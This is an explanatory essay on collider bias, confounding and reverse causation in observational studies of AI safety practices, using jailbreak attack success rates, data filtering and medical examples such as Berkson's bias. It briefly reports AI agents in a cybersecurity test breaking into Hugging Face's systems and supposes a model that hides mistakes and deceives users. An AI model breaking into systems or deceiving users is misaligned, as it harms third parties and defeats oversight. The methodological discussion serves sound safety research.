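# Collider Bias and Reverse Causation in Observational Studies of AI Safety Interventions

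## Why AI safety practices are studied by observation, and how causal diagrams help

A safety practice is any measure that developers take, in training or in deployment, to make an AI model safer. For example, they may remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or filter its output. To find out whether a practice works, researchers often compare existing models that use it with ones that don't. This is an observational study, because the researchers don't choose which models get the practice.

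If models with a safety practice misbehave less than models without it, the practice may be the cause. But the difference could also arise because careful developers adopt the practice along with many other precautions, or because developers shelved the models on which it failed and nobody outside ever tested them. The last of these is a form of collider bias, in which the choice of cases creates an association. A practice can also look harmful because developers adopt it when a model already seems dangerous, which is reverse causation. Medical researchers have argued for years over such errors in the obesity paradox, the finding that among patients with certain chronic diseases, obese patients often outlive thin ones.

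In pre-training, a developer trains a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular use. Post-training then adapts the base model to a use. It includes fine-tuning, which is training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety fine-tuning aims to make the model behave safely, for example by refusing to help build a weapon. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can give different models the same test. The attack success rate is the share of attacks on a model that succeed according to some evaluator. These attacks are usually jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around the model's refusals.

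The evaluator matters more than one might think. It may be a keyword rule, a classifier that detects refusals, or another language model with written scoring criteria, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that these can give different rates for exactly the same responses. Let α be the true share of successful attacks, TPR the share of successes that the evaluator catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

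$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If the true success rate is 10%, an evaluator that catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes will measure a rate of 13.5%. If it wrongly counts 15% of failures, it will measure 22.5%. Two studies using different evaluators could therefore report rates nine points apart for equally safe models because of measurement error alone.

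### Why large training runs are rarely repeated

The clean way to settle the causal question would be to train the model with the practice and again without it, changing nothing else, and to do this several times over, since chance also plays a part in training. The cost rules this out for the largest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the price of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with pre-training alone taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Hardly anybody will pay that twice to learn what one filter on the training data did. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, describe developers who must make design decisions at a scale where they can train a model only once. (A foundation model is a large model that serves as the basis for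 many uses.)

Post-training takes much less computing power than pre-training, so a developer can repeat parts of it. Outsiders often cannot, because many developers do not release their base models. Ordinary development does not produce clean comparisons either. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so one version of a model can differ from the next in many ways at once.

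König and colleagues distinguish three cheaper substitutes. Researchers can run a proper experiment on a stand-in, such as a much smaller model. They can compare published models. Or they can look inside a single training run and treat, say, the individual documents as the cases. A stand-in allows a proper experiment but may not resemble the system it represents. For example, a behaviour that appears only in large models cannot turn up in a small one. Comparing published models provides evidence about real, full-size systems that other people have already paid for, but the researcher has to work out, afterwards and from outside, why some models got the practice and others did not.

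### What "the practice caused it" means

Statisticians make the question exact with potential outcomes. For a given model, let A = 1 if its developer used the practice and A = 0 if not. Let Y(1) be the attack success rate the model would have with the practice and Y(0) the rate it would have without the practice. The effect of the practice on this model is Y(1) − Y(0), and a negative number means that the practice makes the model safer. Nobody can compute this difference for a single model, because the developer either used the practice or didn't, so only one of the two outcomes occurred.

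Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones. The average causal effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over a stated population of models. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference between average and individual effects with an invented example of heart transplants in a family of twenty Greek gods. Ten would die if all of them had the operation, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the operation would kill six who would have lived without it and save six who would have died. A safety practice with no average effect could likewise make some models safer and others less safe.

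What an observational study delivers is something else again: the mean outcome of the models that had the practice minus the mean outcome of the models that did not. Since each model's observed outcome equals its potential outcome under whatever its developer actually did, one can add and subtract E[Y(0) | A = 1] and get

$$E[Y\mid A{=}1]-E[Y\mid A{=}0] = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid A{=}1] + \big(E[Y(0)\mid A{=}1]-E[Y(0)\mid A{=}0]\big).$$

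The left side is what the study measures. The right side is the effect of the practice on the models that had it, plus a remainder, which is how much the two groups would have differed if no developer had used the practice. Everything that can go wrong in drawing a causal conclusion from such a simple comparison is in that remainder, and collecting more data does not shrink it.

### Four shapes in a causal diagram

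A causal diagram can show where such a remainder could come from. It is a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. Two variables can be associated only if an open path of arrows connects them. Hartwig, Feeney and Davies (2025) set out the rules for telling open paths from blocked ones in *D-separation for applied researchers*. Almost all cases involve one of four shapes.

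The simplest path runs directly from cause to effect, as in *data filtering → attack success rate*. This path is open, and the association along it is the effect the researcher wants to estimate.

A confounder is a common cause, as in *data filtering ← developer's budget → attack success rate*. This path is also open, so filtering and attack success rate can be associated even if filtering does nothing. In an invented example, 200 models are split evenly between rich and poor developers, and filtering has no effect on any of them. The rich developers' models have an attack success rate of 10% because more people tested and repaired them, while the poor developers' models have a rate of 30%. Eighty of the rich developers' models and twenty of the poor developers' models had filtered data, so the filtered models average 14% and the unfiltered ones 26%. A study of these models would find a twelve-point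 benefit from filtering even though it has no effect, and all twelve points are the remainder in the equation above. Conditioning on a variable means restricting, stratifying or adjusting the analysis by its value. Conditioning on the confounder closes the path, so among rich developers alone, filtered and unfiltered models both have a rate of 10%.

In *data filtering → hazardous knowledge → attack success rate*, hazardous knowledge is a mediator because filtering works by reducing what the model knows. The path is open and causal. Conditioning on the mediator blocks it, which is a mistake when estimating filtering's total effect. A researcher who compares only models with the same amount of hazardous knowledge leaves out the effect that filtering has by reducing that knowledge.

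A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it on the path. Hartwig and colleagues use the example *sex → height ← childhood nutrition*. A collider blocks its path by default, because two causes of the same thing can be unrelated, but conditioning on it opens the path. Among tall people, women are more likely than men to have been well fed as children, because undernourished women are rarely tall. Sex and nutrition therefore become associated in a group selected for height. Selecting basketball players has much the same effect, because playing basketball is a consequence of height.

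A path is open if the analysis conditions on every collider along it (or on some consequence of that collider) and on nothing else along it. To estimate an effect, the researcher wants the causal paths open and all the others blocked. A variable's role depends on the path. If developer skill affects both a model's hazardous knowledge and its attack success rate, then hazardous knowledge is a mediator on the path *data filtering → hazardous knowledge → attack success rate* and a collider on the path *data filtering → hazardous knowledge ← developer skill → attack success rate*. Adjusting for hazardous knowledge blocks the first path and opens the second.

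All of this depends on having the right diagram. Hartwig and colleagues stress that the rules only help researchers interpret arrows that somebody has already drawn, and that drawing them is the most important step and often the hardest. Drawing them is harder than usual for AI models because the people who know why a developer adopted a practice mostly work for that developer.

### Exchangeability, positivity and no interference

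When can a researcher read a difference between two groups of models as an effect? Three conditions do most of the work.

Exchangeability requires that the models with the practice and the models without it would have had the same average outcomes under the same treatment. In symbols, Y(a) is independent of A, for a = 0 and a = 1. If exchangeability holds, the remainder in the equation is zero. Random assignment produces it by design, while observational studies usually assume a weaker form, exchangeability among models that are alike in a set of measured variables L. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes how exchangeability can fail with a router, a program that passes each user's query to one of several language models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model may appear to perform worse in the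 logs only because its queries were harder.

No amount of data can confirm exchangeability. Hernán and Robins explain that checking it would require knowing what the untreated cases would have done under treatment, and those outcomes never happened. Measuring more variables can make the assumption more believable, but the groups may still differ in ways that were not measured.

Positivity requires that every kind of model had some chance of getting the practice and some chance of not getting it: P(A = a | L = l) > 0 for every value l that occurs in the population. The medical review *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that this must hold for each combination of the variables in L. It fails if, say, every developer of a very large public chatbot uses safety fine-tuning, because the data then contain no chatbot of that size without it to compare against. Researchers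 can often check positivity, unlike exchangeability, by looking for empty cells, meaning combinations of A and L that no model in the sample has. Adding a variable to L makes exchangeability easier to believe (provided the variable is not a collider), but it also divides the sample into smaller cells, more of which will be empty. With a few dozen well-documented models, empty cells appear after adding only a few variables.

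No interference means that one model's outcome does not depend on whether another model had the practice. AI models violate this condition in a way that patients in a trial mostly do not, because developers train models on each other's output. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions smaller models trained this way on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model. If the teacher had safety fine-tuning and the student did not, the student may still learn some of the teacher's refusals. A study would then classify the student as untreated even though it had received part of the treatment through the teacher, and the practice would look less effective than it is.

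A related problem is that "safety fine-tuning" refers to many procedures. Hernán and Robins give the example of a patient whom one surgeon would save and another would kill. "The effect of a heart transplant" then has no definite value until the surgeon is specified. They call the conditions for causal inference from observational data "often heroic", and their examples come from medicine, where there are thousands of cases that are not copied from one another.

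### Foundation-model research as causal inference

Machine-learning researchers have been slow to take up this apparatus. König and colleagues apply it to their own field in general, and their framework fits safety practices without much alteration. They start from a training recipe ψ, which comprises everything about a training run that the developer controls: architecture, data, random seeds and so on. A treatment a is a change to the recipe, and y is any outcome one cares about. The recipe-specific treatment effect is

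$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = E[y(a)\mid\psi] - E[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi],$$

where y(∅) is the outcome of the unchanged recipe. The ψ in the formula is easy to overlook. The definition concerns what the change does to *this* recipe, and the same data filter may do a great deal in one model family and nothing in another.

They then borrow four types of validity from the social sciences. A study that lacks any of them can fail to estimate this quantity. Statistical validity means that, despite chance variation, an estimate from a handful of models is close to what a very large sample would give. Internal validity means that the association the study found is a causal effect. External validity means that an effect found in some recipes holds for the recipe of interest. Construct validity means that the study's treatment and outcome are the ones the research question was about. Experiments on small models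 do well on internal validity, and their main risk is poor external validity. For comparisons of existing models, König and colleagues name internal validity as a "key threat", because of confounding and selection bias (the decision to publish a model can be a collider). Pooling many model families improves statistical validity, but it gives an average effect that may differ from the effect in any one family.

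That verdict is an argument about research designs. It does not establish how large the bias is in a given study, and some comparisons of existing models may still be correct. Their main example of confounding, in which the confounder is calendar time, does include numbers. Newer models reach a given benchmark score with far less computing power than older ones. Better architectures may not explain all of this gain, because training data changed over the same years, and developers increasingly chose it with the benchmark tasks in mind. In the diagram, the path *architecture ← calendar time → training data → benchmark score* is open.

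*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models released before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report pre-training practices of this sort. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adjusting for training data would have blocked the path, but most developers do not publish their data, and retraining all the models on the same data was infeasible. The study instead fine-tuned every model on the same large set of task-relevant examples and tested them again. The newer models' lead fell to half a percentage point on both benchmarks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

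A second test makes the explanation more convincing because the researchers assigned the treatment. They took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. The copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead, and the gap closed again once both originals and copies had the further fine-tuning. König and colleagues call the method powerful but note that, after the extra fine-tuning, the scores measure how well a model adapts to the test task rather than what it gained from pre-training. The study therefore improves internal validity at the expense of some construct validity.

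In that study, whose models date from 2024 at the latest, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found signs that newer models had learned the style of the task rather than memorised the answers. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no lead in the usual format but gained one when the researchers recast the questions as multiple choice. The confounding has since become cruder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that recent base models reproduce complete benchmark questions with their reference answers, which means the test itself was in the pre-training data. Giving every model the same practice on similar tasks would not cancel that advantage.

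Safety practices also spread over time. A study that compares models with a recently adopted practice to models without it is largely comparing newer models to older ones. The newer models may refuse a well-known set of attack prompts simply because those prompts, with suitable refusals, were already in their training data.

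## Collider bias: how choosing cases by a common effect creates an association

Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, explained how two diseases that are unrelated in the general population can be associated among hospital patients. The best-known example uses diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. Either disease can bring a person to hospital, so being in hospital is a collider, and a study of hospital patients conditions on it.

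In a hypothetical version of the example, 10% of 10,000 people have diabetes and 10% have gallbladder disease, independently of each other. Each disease sends a third of the people who have it to hospital, and other illnesses send 10% of the whole population, with each cause acting independently.

| Group | People | Chance of admission | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 60% | 60 |
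| Diabetes only | 900 | 40% | 360 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 900 | 40% | 360 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 10% | 810 |

In the population, 10% of diabetics have gallbladder disease, and so do 10% of everyone else. Among hospital patients, 14% of diabetics have it (60 of 420), compared with 31% of the others (360 of 1,170). A researcher with only the hospital's records might conclude that diabetes protects against gallbladder disease. But diabetics may be in hospital because of their diabetes, while the other patients must be there for another reason, and gallbladder disease is a common one. Researchers readily accept that an unusual sample gives the wrong averages, but Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn in *Collider scope* that researchers often assume the associations will still be about right.

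Collider bias comes from conditioning on the collider, though people often assume that having one in the diagram is enough. A random sample of all 10,000 people would give the right answer, 10% in both groups, even though the same two arrows point into hospital admission. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* illustrates this with medical students who look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which the example assumes are unrelated. Students who use the charts of 10,000 randomly chosen patients find a risk ratio of 1.0. Students who use only the rheumatology clinic's patients are conditioning on clinic attendance, which both diseases cause, so they find a negative association and conclude that gout might be protective.

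### Bayes' rule and the structural definition

Let A and U be two independent causes, each either present (1) or absent (0), and let S = 1 mean that a case is in the sample. Bayes' rule gives the odds of U among selected cases with A = a:

$$\frac{P(U{=}1\mid A{=}a,S{=}1)}{P(U{=}0\mid A{=}a,S{=}1)}=\frac{P(U{=}1)}{P(U{=}0)}\times\frac{P(S{=}1\mid A{=}a,U{=}1)}{P(S{=}1\mid A{=}a,U{=}0)}.$$

Because the causes are independent in the population, the first factor on the right is the same whether or not A is present. Any association among the selected cases must therefore come from the last factor, which is how much U raises the chance of selection. In the hospital example, the odds of gallbladder disease start at 1 to 9. Gallbladder disease raises the chance of admission from 40% to 60% among diabetics, which multiplies those odds by 1.5, and from 10% to 40% among everyone else, which multiplies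 them by 4.

Dividing the odds for A = 1 by the odds for A = 0 gives the odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no association. If p₁₁ is the chance of selection with both causes present, p₁₀ the chance with only A, and so on, then

$$\text{OR}_{\text{selected}}=\text{OR}_{\text{population}}\times\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}.$$

*The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) shows that this holds even if A and U were associated to begin with. For the hospital patients, the multiplier is (0.6 × 0.1)/(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.375.

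*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) defines selection bias as the bias from conditioning on a common effect of two variables, where one is the exposure or a cause of the exposure and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. Epidemiologists had previously given separate names to many biases with this structure, such as volunteer bias and bias from patients dropping out of a study. In AI research, a developer's decision to release a model may be such a common effect.

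### When the causes stay independent

The multiplier equals 1, and independent causes stay independent among the selected, exactly when the selection probability is a product of two separate factors:

$$P(S{=}1\mid A,U)=g(A)\cdot h(U).$$

The hospital patients don't meet this condition, but the people who stayed at home do:

| Group | People | Chance of staying home | At home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 40% | 40 |
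| Diabetes only | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 90% | 7,290 |

Here, either disease cuts the chance of staying home by a third, whether or not the person has the other disease. Among people at home, gallbladder disease is therefore equally common in diabetics and everyone else, at 6.9%, which is lower than in the population. To stay home, a person has to avoid every separate cause of admission, and the chances of avoiding separate causes multiply, while the chances of admission don't. Hernán and colleagues describe the same pattern when two causes of death work through unrelated mechanisms: the causes are associated among the dead but not among survivors. They add that conditioning on a common effect always associates its independent causes within at least one level of the effect, but not necessarily within all of them.

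It is therefore not enough that two causes act separately. The diseases in this example do act separately, and the patients still show a strong association. Nor is it enough that the causes don't interact in a logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The condition concerns interaction on the log scale, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, write it for an exposure A and an outcome Y as

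$$\log P(S{=}1\mid A,Y)=\delta_0+\delta_1A+\delta_2Y+\delta_3AY.$$

Selection then shifts the log odds ratio by exactly δ₃. If Y is a continuous measurement with residual variance σ², selection shifts the regression coefficient of A by δ₃σ². Both shifts are zero when δ₃ is zero, however strongly A and Y each affect selection. But selection can distort a risk ratio even when δ₃ is zero, if A has a real effect on Y and Y affects selection.

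Conditioning on a descendant of the collider, meaning anything further along the arrows, has a similar effect because the descendant carries information about the collider. A researcher can therefore condition on hospital admission without ever looking at it. Suppose that 60% of the people admitted to hospital later take a certain drug, against 10% of those who stayed home. The chance of taking the drug is then 40% for people with both diseases, 30% for people with one and 15% for people with neither. Among drug takers, gallbladder disease affects 13% of diabetics and 18% of the others, for an odds ratio of 0.67. This association is weaker than the one among patients, where the odds ratio is 0.375, because the drug is an imperfect sign of admission. If only patients took the drug, and all of them were equally likely to, the odds ratio among drug takers would also be 0.375.

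### What sets the sign

According to Jiang and Ding, the selection probabilities in Berkson's own examples produced positive associations. Textbook examples, however, mostly show a negative association, and the medical review *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes Berkson's bias as producing one.

Hernán and colleagues explain that the sign of the association depends on how the causes combine. If either cause is enough for selection, the causes become negatively associated among the selected, because the absence of one makes the other more likely. If selection requires both causes, they become positively associated. Suppose neither disease alone raised the chance of admission to hospital but the two together did, so that the chance was 10% with neither disease, 10% with either one alone and 60% with both. The odds ratio among patients would then be 6 instead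 of 0.375. A causal diagram has the same two arrows in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

Collider bias has produced both positive and negative associations in real data. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a 1979 study in which David Sackett used interviews with random samples of the general population. Respiratory disease and diseases of the bones and joints were practically unrelated overall, with relative odds of 1.06, but the relative odds were 4.06 among people who had been in hospital in the previous six months. Autopsies tend to show negative associations, because one lethal disease is enough to bring someone to autopsy. *The Berkson bias in action* (Conn, Snyder and Atterbury, 1979) describes earlier findings that two lethal diseases coincide less often at autopsy than their separate frequencies would suggest.

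The association also depends on the comparison group. In the invented hospital, 14% of gallbladder patients have diabetes, against 31% of the other patients, so the association is negative. Suppose a researcher instead compared them with patients who have a broken hip, which puts nearly everybody in hospital whether or not they have diabetes. About 10% of those patients would have diabetes, as in the population, and the association would be positive. Something like this seems to have happened in research on malaria and salmonella infection in children. Catalog of Bias reports an odds ratio of 0.4 when the controls were uninfected children and 1.9 when they were children with another bacterial infection. Other evidence suggests that malaria does raise the risk of salmonella infection, so the 1.9 is at least in the right direction.

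If the two causes push selection in opposite directions, the bias tends to be positive. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, prove that the bias must then be positive either among the selected or among the rejected. When the causes push the same way, it must be negative in at least one of those groups. Determining the sign among the selected requires some knowledge of how the two causes interact in their effect on selection. Jiang and Ding show that if both causes push the same way and their interaction is zero or negative, the odds ratio among the selected is at most the true one. They apply this to a study that found an odds ratio of 1.42 between antibiotic use in pregnancy and sudden infant death. If antibiotic use and infant death both made selection into the study more likely, without a positive interaction, the true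 odds ratio is at least 1.42. This bound requires rough knowledge of how the selection worked, but not exact selection probabilities.

### What sets the size

Sander Greenland (2003) compared collider bias with confounding in simple models and found that conditioning on a common effect of exposure and disease can often bias a result as much as omitting a confounder. Collider bias tended to be smaller when it came through a longer path. Epidemiologists long treated the bias as minor, and the Society for Epidemiologic Research (2017) connects that view with Greenland's paper, although the paper was less dismissive than this suggests. The Society also notes that other researchers later proposed collider bias as the reason for a reversed association that had puzzled specialists in newborn health for decades. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Greenland assumed no interactions on the odds ratio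 scale. This is a serious limitation, because a different interaction was enough to change the association in the hospital example from 0.375 to 6.

The longer routes are weaker because the association has to pass through more links. Suppose gallbladder disease raises the risk of a later complication from 10% to 30%, while diabetes has no effect on it. Gallbladder disease is 16.5 percentage points rarer among diabetic patients than among the others, so diabetes appears to lower the risk by 3.3 points (16.5 × 0.20). The same multiplication applies if U is a model's latent hazard, its unmeasured tendency to behave harmfully. The bias in a safety comparison then depends on how much selection makes the hazard differ between the two groups and how much the hazard affects the measured outcome.

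Stricter selection usually increases the bias. In simulations in the 2023 preprint of Gkatzionis and colleagues' paper, the bias grew as the selected share of the population fell from 90% to 10%. The bias is limited when nearly every case is selected, because the selection probabilities are all close to 1 and cannot differ by much. A small share does not increase the bias by itself, since halving all four selection probabilities would halve the sample but leave the multiplier unchanged.

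### Telling it apart from its neighbours

In practice, collider bias and confounding can be hard to separate. Hernán and colleagues imagine a study of whether physical activity prevents heart disease, carried out only among firefighters. People who like physical activity are more active and more likely to become firefighters. Parents' social position affects who becomes a firefighter and, through childhood diet, who gets heart disease. Activity and heart disease have no common cause, so a study of a random sample of the population would need no adjustment. But among firefighters the two are associated, and the researcher has to adjust for parents' social position as if it were a confounder.

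Random assignment removes confounding but does not prevent selection afterwards. In another of their examples, patients with HIV drop out of a trial either because of the treatment's side effects or because they are very ill. The treated patients who stay despite the side effects are then less ill than the untreated patients who stay, so a useless treatment looks helpful. The terminology is also confusing, because many economists use "selection bias" for what epidemiologists call confounding by indication, where the sickest patients get the treatment.

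In Simpson's paradox, an association has one sign in the whole data set and the opposite sign in every subgroup. Either a confounder or a collider can produce this reversal. The researcher should trust the subgroup associations if the variable that defines the subgroups is a confounder, as the developer's budget was in the invented filtering example, and the overall association if it is a collider that confounds nothing. The researcher cannot tell which it is from the data alone.

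Regression to the mean concerns a single variable measured twice. Suppose 100 models all have a true attack success rate of 20%, and a researcher tries 50 attacks on each. By luck alone, the ten models with the highest scores will average about 30%. With 50 fresh attacks on each, those ten will average about 20%, and any practice their developers adopted in between will seem to have lowered the rate by ten percentage points. This happens without a second cause because the researcher selected the models by a noisy score.

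Selected cases may also respond differently to the practice than other cases do. Suppose a data filter lowers the attack success rate by 20 points in small models and by 5 points in large ones, and half of all models are large. A benchmark that accepts only large models will show a 5-point effect, which is correct for those models but understates the 12.5-point average across all models. Size is not a collider here if filtering has no effect on size and developers filter without regard to it. *Invited Commentary: Selection Bias Without Colliders* (Hernán, 2017) discusses this kind of bias, which can arise only if the practice has an effect, whereas collider bias can produce an association even when the practice has none.

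In 2022, Haidong Lu and colleagues proposed calling both of these selection bias and labeling them type 1 and type 2. Mathur and Shpitser (2024) explain the scheme in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*. Type 1 is the gap between the study's estimate and the true average effect among the selected cases, and conditioning on a collider can produce it. Type 2 is the gap between the true effect among the selected cases and the true effect in the whole population, and the total error is the sum of the two. A study with no type 1 bias can still be useful, even if its cases are unusual. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) gives the example of the classic study of smoking and lung cancer, whose subjects were all British doctors.

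Mathur and Shpitser also find a difficulty in the scheme. If the treatment affects selection, "the selected cases" are not a fixed group. In their example, a company gives its staff more control over their work in order to reduce sick days, and the programme also affects who stays with the company. With R(a) = 1 for people who would be on the staff under treatment a, the company might want to know

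$$E[Y(1)\mid R(1){=}1]-E[Y(0)\mid R(0){=}1],$$

which they call the net treatment difference. It compares the staff the company would have with the programme to the staff it would have without it, and these may be different people. Sick days per employee could rise even if the programme reduced them for every single person, because people with chronic illnesses who would otherwise have left might stay. A safety practice that helps models get released raises the same problem: the average released model could become more dangerous even though the practice made every model safer.

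## Reverse causation: when danger brings about the safety practice

A study of every model ever trained, released or not, would have no collider bias from the choice of cases. But safeguards could still look harmful because of reverse causation, in which the supposed outcome, or an early form of it, causes the supposed intervention.

### Incidents that come before the safeguard

In an invented example, 40 of 200 models had a serious incident last year. Developers then added a new safeguard to 30 of those 40 models and to 16 of the other 160.

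| Models | Incident last year | No incident | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 30 | 16 | 65% |
| Unguarded | 10 | 144 | 6.5% |

Past incidents are ten times as common among the guarded models, even though the safeguard could not have affected them. The table reflects how developers react to incidents, since they added the safeguard to 75% of the models with an incident and 10% of the models without one. The odds ratio is 27 whether one compares the odds of an incident between guarded and unguarded models or the odds of a safeguard between models with and without an incident. A researcher therefore cannot tell which came first from any statistical test on these four numbers. The researcher needs dates, and should count only harm that occurred after the developer added the safeguard.

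Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026, after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, isolating its training infrastructure and expanding its monitoring. The pause covered some training of Astra, a model that had no part in the incident. An incident involving one model can therefore lead to safeguards on another, and a researcher who checks the dates for each model separately would miss the connection.

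Comparing dates also fails to rule out reverse causation when the harm begins long before anybody records it. Epidemiologists call this protopathic bias. For example, doctors usually treat eczema with a steroid cream first and may turn to tacrolimus ointment if the cream fails. A rare skin lymphoma can look like eczema for years. Patients with the lymphoma respond less well to the cream, so they are more likely to move on to the ointment. When a doctor later recognises the cancer, it seems to have begun after the ointment.

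Øland, Ranch and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse causation bias*, simulated this process assuming that neither treatment affects the cancer. In their main setting, doctors at first recognised only a quarter of the lymphomas. They moved 25% of the misdiagnosed patients from cream to ointment, but only 5% of the patients who really had eczema. The median hazard ratio was 3.09, so ointment users appeared to develop lymphoma at about three times the rate of cream users, and 99.7% of the simulated studies found a statistically significant difference. The bias depended heavily on how differently doctors treated the two groups. When they moved 20% of the eczema patients instead of 5%, the ratio fell to 1.14. When they kept that figure at 5% but moved 40% of the misdiagnosed patients instead of 25%, the ratio rose to 5.43.

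The researchers work for LEO Pharma, which sells tacrolimus ointment and so has an interest in the result. Their simulation shows how large the bias could be, but it does not show that the bias explains the association in real patients.

A common remedy is to ignore any cancer that doctors diagnose within a year or two of starting the drug. Øland and colleagues point out that this fails when the correct diagnosis takes longer, as it did for most of their misdiagnosed patients, and that a longer gap may discard real effects of the drug. The same thing can happen with sleeping pills and dementia. Doctors commonly prescribe benzodiazepines for insomnia and agitation, which can be early symptoms of dementia, and *Exposome influences* suggests this is the likely reason that findings are inconsistent on whether the pills raise the risk. Undiagnosed illness can also make people lose weight, which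 matters for the obesity paradox.

An AI developer might notice in testing that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, and install a monitor. If users discover serious deception six months later, the monitor will predate the discovery, even though the model's tendency to deceive came before both. Excluding the first few months of incidents discards a larger share of the data than it would in medicine, since developers may replace a model within a year.

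### Confounding by indication

In confounding by indication, an existing risk causes both the safeguard and the later harm (*safeguard ← latent hazard → later harm*). This differs from strict reverse causation because the harm comes after the safeguard. The distinction blurs when the existing risk is an early stage of the harm, as with the undiagnosed lymphoma.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which doctors often prescribe late in the course of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. Insulin can therefore seem to cause heart attacks. Drug researchers know this problem well and call it confounding by indication. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* found that 38 of 117 articles mentioned it, more than any other specific form of confounding.

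Suppose a safeguard halves the chance that a model causes serious harm. Without it, the chance is 20% for dangerous models and 2% for mild ones. Developers add the safeguard to 90 of 100 dangerous models but only 10 of 100 mild ones.

| Models | Number | Chance of harm | Expected harmful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, guarded | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Dangerous, unguarded | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Mild, guarded | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
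| Mild, unguarded | 90 | 2% | 1.8 |

Overall, 9.1% of the guarded models cause harm, half the 18.2% that would have done so without the safeguard. Only 3.8% of the unguarded models cause harm, so comparing the two groups makes the safeguard appear to more than double the harm. The observed difference of +5.3 points is the sum of the safeguard's true effect on the guarded models, −9.1 points, and the 14.4-point difference that would have existed without it.

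Stratifying by danger recovers the right answer. Among dangerous models, the harm rate is 10% with the safeguard and 20% without it, and among mild models it is 1% with the safeguard and 2% without it. Across all 200 models, the rate would be 5.5% if every model had the safeguard and 11% if none did.

This stops working if developers guard all 100 dangerous models, because positivity then fails. The researcher can still see that the safeguard lowers the rate among mild models from 2% to 1%, but this is equally consistent with halving the harm and with subtracting one percentage point. Without the safeguard, the dangerous models would have had a rate of 20% in the first case and 11% in the second. Studying more mild models would not help the researcher choose between these.

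Stratifying also requires a good measure of what the developers were reacting to. Suppose the researcher has only a public benchmark, which correctly labels 80% of dangerous models and 80% of mild ones, whether or not they have the safeguard. With the original numbers, the harm rate among models labelled dangerous would be 9.8% with the safeguard and 7.5% without it. Among models labelled mild, it would be 7.2% with the safeguard and 2.5% without it. The safeguard would still look harmful in both groups, even though the benchmark is reasonably accurate.

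The researcher needs the information that the developer acted on. If a developer assigns safeguards strictly by an internal test score, adjusting for that score removes the confounding even if the score is a poor measure of the true hazard, provided that positivity holds. Outsiders rarely have the score. The router that sends harder queries to a larger model is an easier case because its developer has a log of the prompts. Even there, Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the other logged information are enough for the adjustment.

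### Developers who tie safeguards to risk

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with much stronger protections than Claude Sonnet 4 had. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did better on tasks related to acquiring viruses and that its behaviour worried the experts who probed it. Sonnet 4 improved less and did not come close to the company's thresholds of concern. Opus 4 therefore got the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include tighter security against theft and classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but applied them as a precaution and said it might remove them if further tests proved reassuring.

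A comparison from October 2025 could easily mislead someone who did not know this policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour in an automated assessment than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Haiku 4.5 had ASL-2 protections and the other two had the stronger ASL-3, so across these three models stronger protection goes with worse behaviour. But Anthropic chose ASL-2 for Haiku 4.5 because the model posed only limited weapons risks. The extra ASL-3 protections are aimed at weapons and theft, so they probably had little effect on general misbehaviour.

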